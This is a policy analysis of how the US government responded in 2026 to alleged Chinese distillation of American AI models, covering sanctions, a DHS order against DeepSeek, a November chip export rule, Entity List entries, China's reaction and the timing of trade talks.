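In August the White House settled on a framework that lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The White House did not plan to publish the text. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the text explicitly bars any reading of it as restricting open models that have already been released. K3's weights had already been released, so the framework did not restrict K3 or its users.

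Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". A review that depends on a company wanting Washington's goodwill has little influence over a laboratory in Beijing. He said officials were still separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian thought the treatment of open models might nonetheless give Chinese developers a "boost". That effect is probably small as long as the reviews are voluntary, because an American company that finds them a burden can skip them. To Kyle Chan of Brookings, the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". If he is right, some officials had a reason to leave Moonshot alone that was unrelated to Beijing or the law.

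### Sanctions for a different theft

The October sanctions stemmed from the criminal case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who founded the startup Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. In January a jury convicted him of economic espionage and of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (Associated Press, 2026). The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the startup incubator MiraclePlus, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake.

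The United States used the 2023 law on trade secret theft, which it had first applied in February to a Russian broker of hacking tools. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists five penalties for each MiraclePlus fund it names, the fewest the law allows: a freeze on property, a cap on American bank loans, a ban on foreign exchange, a ban on bank transfers, and a ban on significant American investment. OFAC also issued a general licence so that others could wind down their dealings with some of the companies.

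The freeze prohibits all transactions with the funds "except for the importation of goods". If the government used the same law against Moonshot, an American who wanted to download K3 might cite that exception. The defence would be weak, because sanctions laws usually define goods to exclude technical data.

Prosecutors had a strong theft case against Ding because they could identify both the thief and the secrets, and a jury convicted him. Officials have published nothing comparable about Moonshot, and Claude's ordinary answers may not be secrets.

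### The order against DeepSeek

At almost the same time, the Department of Homeland Security used a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains to order civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the department feared the technology could "track or digitally fingerprint" users and send sensitive data to China.

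The order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's technology. That goes further than the stated fears justify, since an American product that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers sends DeepSeek no data.

The order's cover gives 24 July as its original release date, two days after Bessent's post, but the department filed it on 19 October and published it the next day, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). Officials may have finished the order in the week of the threat and then held it for almost three months. But it was not a response to K3, since it names a different developer and applies only to the government's own systems.

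### The November rule on overseas chips

The measure most likely to hurt Moonshot restricts access to chips and doesn't mention models or distillation. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even to its offices in other countries. Commerce restated this in guidance on 31 May, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But a Chinese laboratory could rent time on chips someone else owned. Kratsios's claim in July that Moonshot had used GB300s in Thailand concerned this kind of access.

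The November rule closes much of that gap. It applies when the exporter or owner knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a "total processing performance" of 12 million. A chip's score on that measure is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit works out at

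$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

or a few hundred of the much faster GB300s. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same score. That cluster would be about 2.7 times over the limit. A Chinese laboratory can still rent enough for experiments or a modest service, but not enough to train a leading model at one site.

Suppose it rents 500 H100s at each of four data centres instead. Each site is under the limit, but the rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as a unit. Chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, so the rule would probably count the four sites together, as 2,000 chips. It might not if each site handled customers' questions separately.

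Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that will want Nvidia's next generation of chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of Commerce's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January.

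Commerce also required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but excluded qualifying American companies there. It exempted systems used by online retailers and social media companies, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). A Chinese shopping site can therefore keep renting chips to recommend products, which suggests officials were targeting companies that train models.

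In the same document, Commerce deleted an export-control category for AI model weights. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025 to stop the most advanced closed American models from leaving the country. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule containing it. The category never applied to Americans downloading Chinese weights, so its removal does not affect K3.

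#### What Moonshot expects

Reuters' sources say Moonshot expects major releases to be at least a year apart, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing. That would raise the average age of its newest major model from three months to at least six. Three extra months is a large difference, because the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the frontier.

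That forecast assumes a complete cut-off, but the rule allows small rentals, a grace period and licences. The sources were also anonymous. But The Business Times reports a similar warning that the rule could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which is already late, until the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. Data-centre owners in Asia evidently took the rule seriously, because they had begun sounding out American customers to replace Chinese ones.

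In July, Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's commerce ministry, argued that American restrictions would be hard to enforce, partly because Chinese AI does not depend entirely on American computing (Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). That reason is compatible with Moonshot's forecast, in which the company would still release models, but half as often.

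### Megaspeed and the Alibaba subsidiary

Commerce filed the Entity List entries for Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November, citing only a risk of diversion. All seven are in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, and none is known to develop models.

The Megaspeed case predates K3. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. The listing came 17 months later, so it was unlikely to stop many direct sales of new Nvidia chips to Megaspeed, though it also covers resellers and ordinary servers and networking equipment.

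One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to a Reuters report cited by CNBC. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal avenue to protect its rights. Listing Apex was the closest Washington came to listing one of the laboratories it had accused of distillation. But the restrictions apply to what Apex can buy, and Americans can still download Alibaba's Qwen models.

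Politics in Washington may explain the timing better than anything Moonshot did. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive earlier in November after reports about his personal life, including a relationship with a former Megaspeed employee. He returned later that month. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which draws on CNN's reporting, says the affair increased public scrutiny of how Commerce regulated chip sales abroad.

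### China's response

China's commerce ministry answered Bessent and Kratsios on 27 July. A spokesperson called the American approach "AI hegemony" and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that substantially harmed Chinese interests, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry also pointed out that some Chinese models had been released around the same time as leading American ones.

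That is a fair objection to a claim that one model was copied from another released only weeks earlier, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic's February accusation, which concerned older Claude models. A lab could learn from last year's Claude and still release its own model on the same day Anthropic releases this year's.

More pointedly, the ministry said that many American companies, none of which it named, had distilled Chinese models, and that the complaint was therefore a double standard. Even if they had, the cases are only loosely comparable. Chinese laboratories publish many of their weights under permissive licences, so an American developer can run such a model on its own machines and train on the answers without opening a false account. The charge of a double standard would be stronger if American companies had broken a Chinese developer's terms. Reuters reported in November that Chinese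 officials had also defended distillation as a standard technique during talks with the Americans in July.

The spokesperson cited the nearly 200 American startups that had written to Trump, and unnamed American multinationals that supported the use of Chinese models. Beijing was in effect repeating the arguments of Huang and his allies, which probably didn't help their case with security officials in Washington.

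China repeated its warning after each later step. The commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" over the October sanctions but did not specify any. After the November chip rule, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of economic coercion that ran counter to the two countries' "common understandings" (Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026)).

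#### Limits on China's own open models

Beijing, unlike Washington, could stop Chinese developers from publishing weights. On 24 July, Uren wrote of emerging reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models. He thought the government would grow uncomfortable with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove, even though openness has won Chinese companies users abroad.

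Beijing does not appear to have imposed any such limits by early December. Moonshot published K3's weights three days after Uren wrote, and those of K3.1 Pro in early November. If Beijing did impose limits, American companies could keep the models they had but would get no new ones. That would do more to end American reliance on Chinese models than any measure Washington took in 2026.

### How trade talks affected the timing

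The two governments had already exchanged concessions on the Entity List and minerals. In September 2025, Commerce extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, it suspended that extension for a year. In exchange, China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The US suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register notice.

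In June, Reuters' sources gave a similar reason for Commerce's failure to publish DeepSeek's listing. There is therefore good evidence that diplomacy delayed additions to the Entity List, at least up to the summer.

The administration's actions in November look less restrained. Commerce released the chip rule on the 16th, as Trump set off for Asia, and the rule took effect on the day he was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response (Hindustan Times, *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, 2026), and a deadline on a minerals deal was approaching (Stan, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, 2026). If the administration had wanted above all to avoid annoying Beijing, it would have waited a week. It did file the Megaspeed entries four days after the planned meeting, but there is no public evidence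 that the summit determined that date.

### A bargaining move or a choice of easier tools

One possible reading is that Bessent wanted something to trade and never meant to sanction anyone. This fits his wording, since "on the table" commits him to nothing, and it fits the lack of any penalty for distillation after the September advisory. The 2025 suspension also shows that this administration will give up Entity List restrictions for a good enough offer.

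But a bargaining threat normally comes with a demand, and officials have not said publicly what Moonshot or Beijing would have to do to avoid sanctions. The November rule also fits this reading poorly, because it probably does Chinese laboratories more harm than sanctions on Moonshot alone would have, and Trump's government issued it at the most sensitive moment of the year. The rule could itself have been meant for bargaining, though, since Commerce can be generous or strict with licences before the February deadline.

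The alternative is that officials wanted to slow Chinese laboratories and chose tools that were easier to enforce than a ban on downloadable files. Data centres full of Nvidia chips are easier to police than copies of K3 on companies' own disks, because they are large and expensive and their owners need more American chips. The best evidence for this reading is that the press release from BIS (2026) describes the chip rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although Commerce normally writes export rules. Bessent had also challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room that month, amid a dispute over chip sales abroad. So Bessent, who made the July threat, did act against Chinese laboratories, but through Commerce's powers and on different grounds.

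The difficulty of banning weights explains why Washington didn't ban K3, but not why it didn't sanction Moonshot. Bessent had threatened to sanction developers, which would have been fairly easy. OFAC could have frozen Moonshot's American assets and cut off its API customers without tracking down downloaded files. The weakness of the "theft" case partly explains why it didn't, as perhaps does some officials' wish to keep cheap open models available. Trade was probably also part of the reason.

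On the whole, diplomacy better explains the stalled listings before the summer, while a choice of tools better fits the record from October onwards. Commerce's licence decisions in February should help to distinguish between the two explanations. If it refuses licences even while trade talks are going well, officials probably want the restrictions for their own sake, but if it grants them freely after a deal on minerals, the rule was at least partly meant for bargaining.

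### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. If the two distillation bills lapse with the old Congress, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, though the unanimous committee vote in April suggests the bills would have support.

A law like Hagerty's Senate bill, which requires sanctions unless the President waives them, would make it harder for Trump to withhold sanctions for the sake of a trade deal. He could veto such a bill, but Congress could override him with a two-thirds vote in each house.

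Congress can put pressure on the administration without passing a law. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of "intense congressional oversight" of chip diversion. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, is in line to chair it, and the committee handles sanctions and export controls. As chair, she could call officials to explain why Commerce never published DeepSeek's listing. Her complaints about Nvidia have mostly concerned chips, so she will probably push hardest on those. A statute that clearly covered remote access, like the amendment Representative Lawler proposed in the spring, would also strengthen the legal basis for the November rule.

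A ban on using Chinese weights looks less likely. Neither distillation bill includes one, and some leading Democrats, such as Mark Warner, see the value of open models.
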